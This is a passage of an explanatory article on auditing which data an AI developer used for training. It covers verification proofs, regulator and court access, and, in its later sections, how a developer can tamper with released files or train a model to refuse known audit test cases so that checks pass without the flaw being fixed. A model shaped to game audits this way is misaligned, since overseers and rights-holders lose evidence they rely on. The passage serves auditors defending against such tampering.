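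In principle, cryptography could prove which data a developer used without revealing it, but Choi and colleagues considered such methods impractically slow. Later in 2023, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* still described research on verifiable training proofs as "nascent". It said developers typically didn't use the verification tools they had and made general claims that nobody could check, especially about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

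### Orders from regulators and courts

When a developer won't cooperate, a regulator or a court may be able to compel it. These are the main routes to information that the released files don't contain:

| Route | What the auditor sees | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The data, code and logs that the developer agrees to show | Auditors the developer accepts | The developer chooses what to show |
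| Proof of training data | A transcript, with checks that it matches the weights | An auditor trusted with the developer's secrets | Misses small additions and doesn't cover reinforcement learning |
| Regulator's request | Internal documents, and sometimes the model itself | The regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | The public may never learn the results |
| Court-ordered inspection | Data relevant to the dispute | The parties' lawyers and experts | Needs a lawsuit, and a settlement can end it early |

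The AI Office doesn't look for particular works, so an author can't rely on it to find a book. In the United States, LawAI expects the ruling on xAI's challenge to California's law to matter for other AI transparency laws. A duty to show records privately to an inspector may be easier to defend than a duty to publish them, but this case may not settle that.

Court-ordered inspection probably gives the best evidence of whether specific material was in the training data, since experts can search the data itself and anyone who withholds part of it risks a court penalty. But it is slow and expensive, and confidentiality orders can keep the results from people outside the case.

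Weak tests on released files are more useful when auditors can also search the developer's records. In the earlier example, only four of the 14 flags were correct, which is far too few to justify 14 accusations. But the flagged datasets would make a rather good list to search for in those records. Each is about 14 times as likely as a randomly chosen dataset to be in the training data, and the search would settle each case.

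### Files altered to mislead auditors

A developer who expects an audit can alter the files beforehand by pruning rare tokens, renumbering the vocabulary or disturbing the parts of the weights that a fingerprint depends on. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows about a black-box test can also change how the model responds to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, the developer could train the model to refuse whenever someone supplies the opening of a famous novel.

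If the developer may have tampered with the files to remove evidence, an auditor should conclude almost nothing from failing to find signs that the model was trained on a particular book or is linked to another model. Successfully extracting a book's text is nearly as informative as it would be without tampering, because few developers would want their model to reproduce a pirated novel.

Auditors should be particularly careful with evidence that helps the developer and that the developer could easily have forged. For example, a company that wants to appear to have trained only on licensed text could build the tokenizer from a licensed collection and train the model on something else. Every test on the vocabulary would then support the company's claim.

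Open weights give auditors one advantage over a hosted service. They can run tests on their own machines, so the developer doesn't learn which passages they tried and can't adjust the model in response. To benefit from this, auditors should keep some test passages secret, choose the threshold before seeing the results, and publish a hash of each file they tested in case the developer later replaces it.
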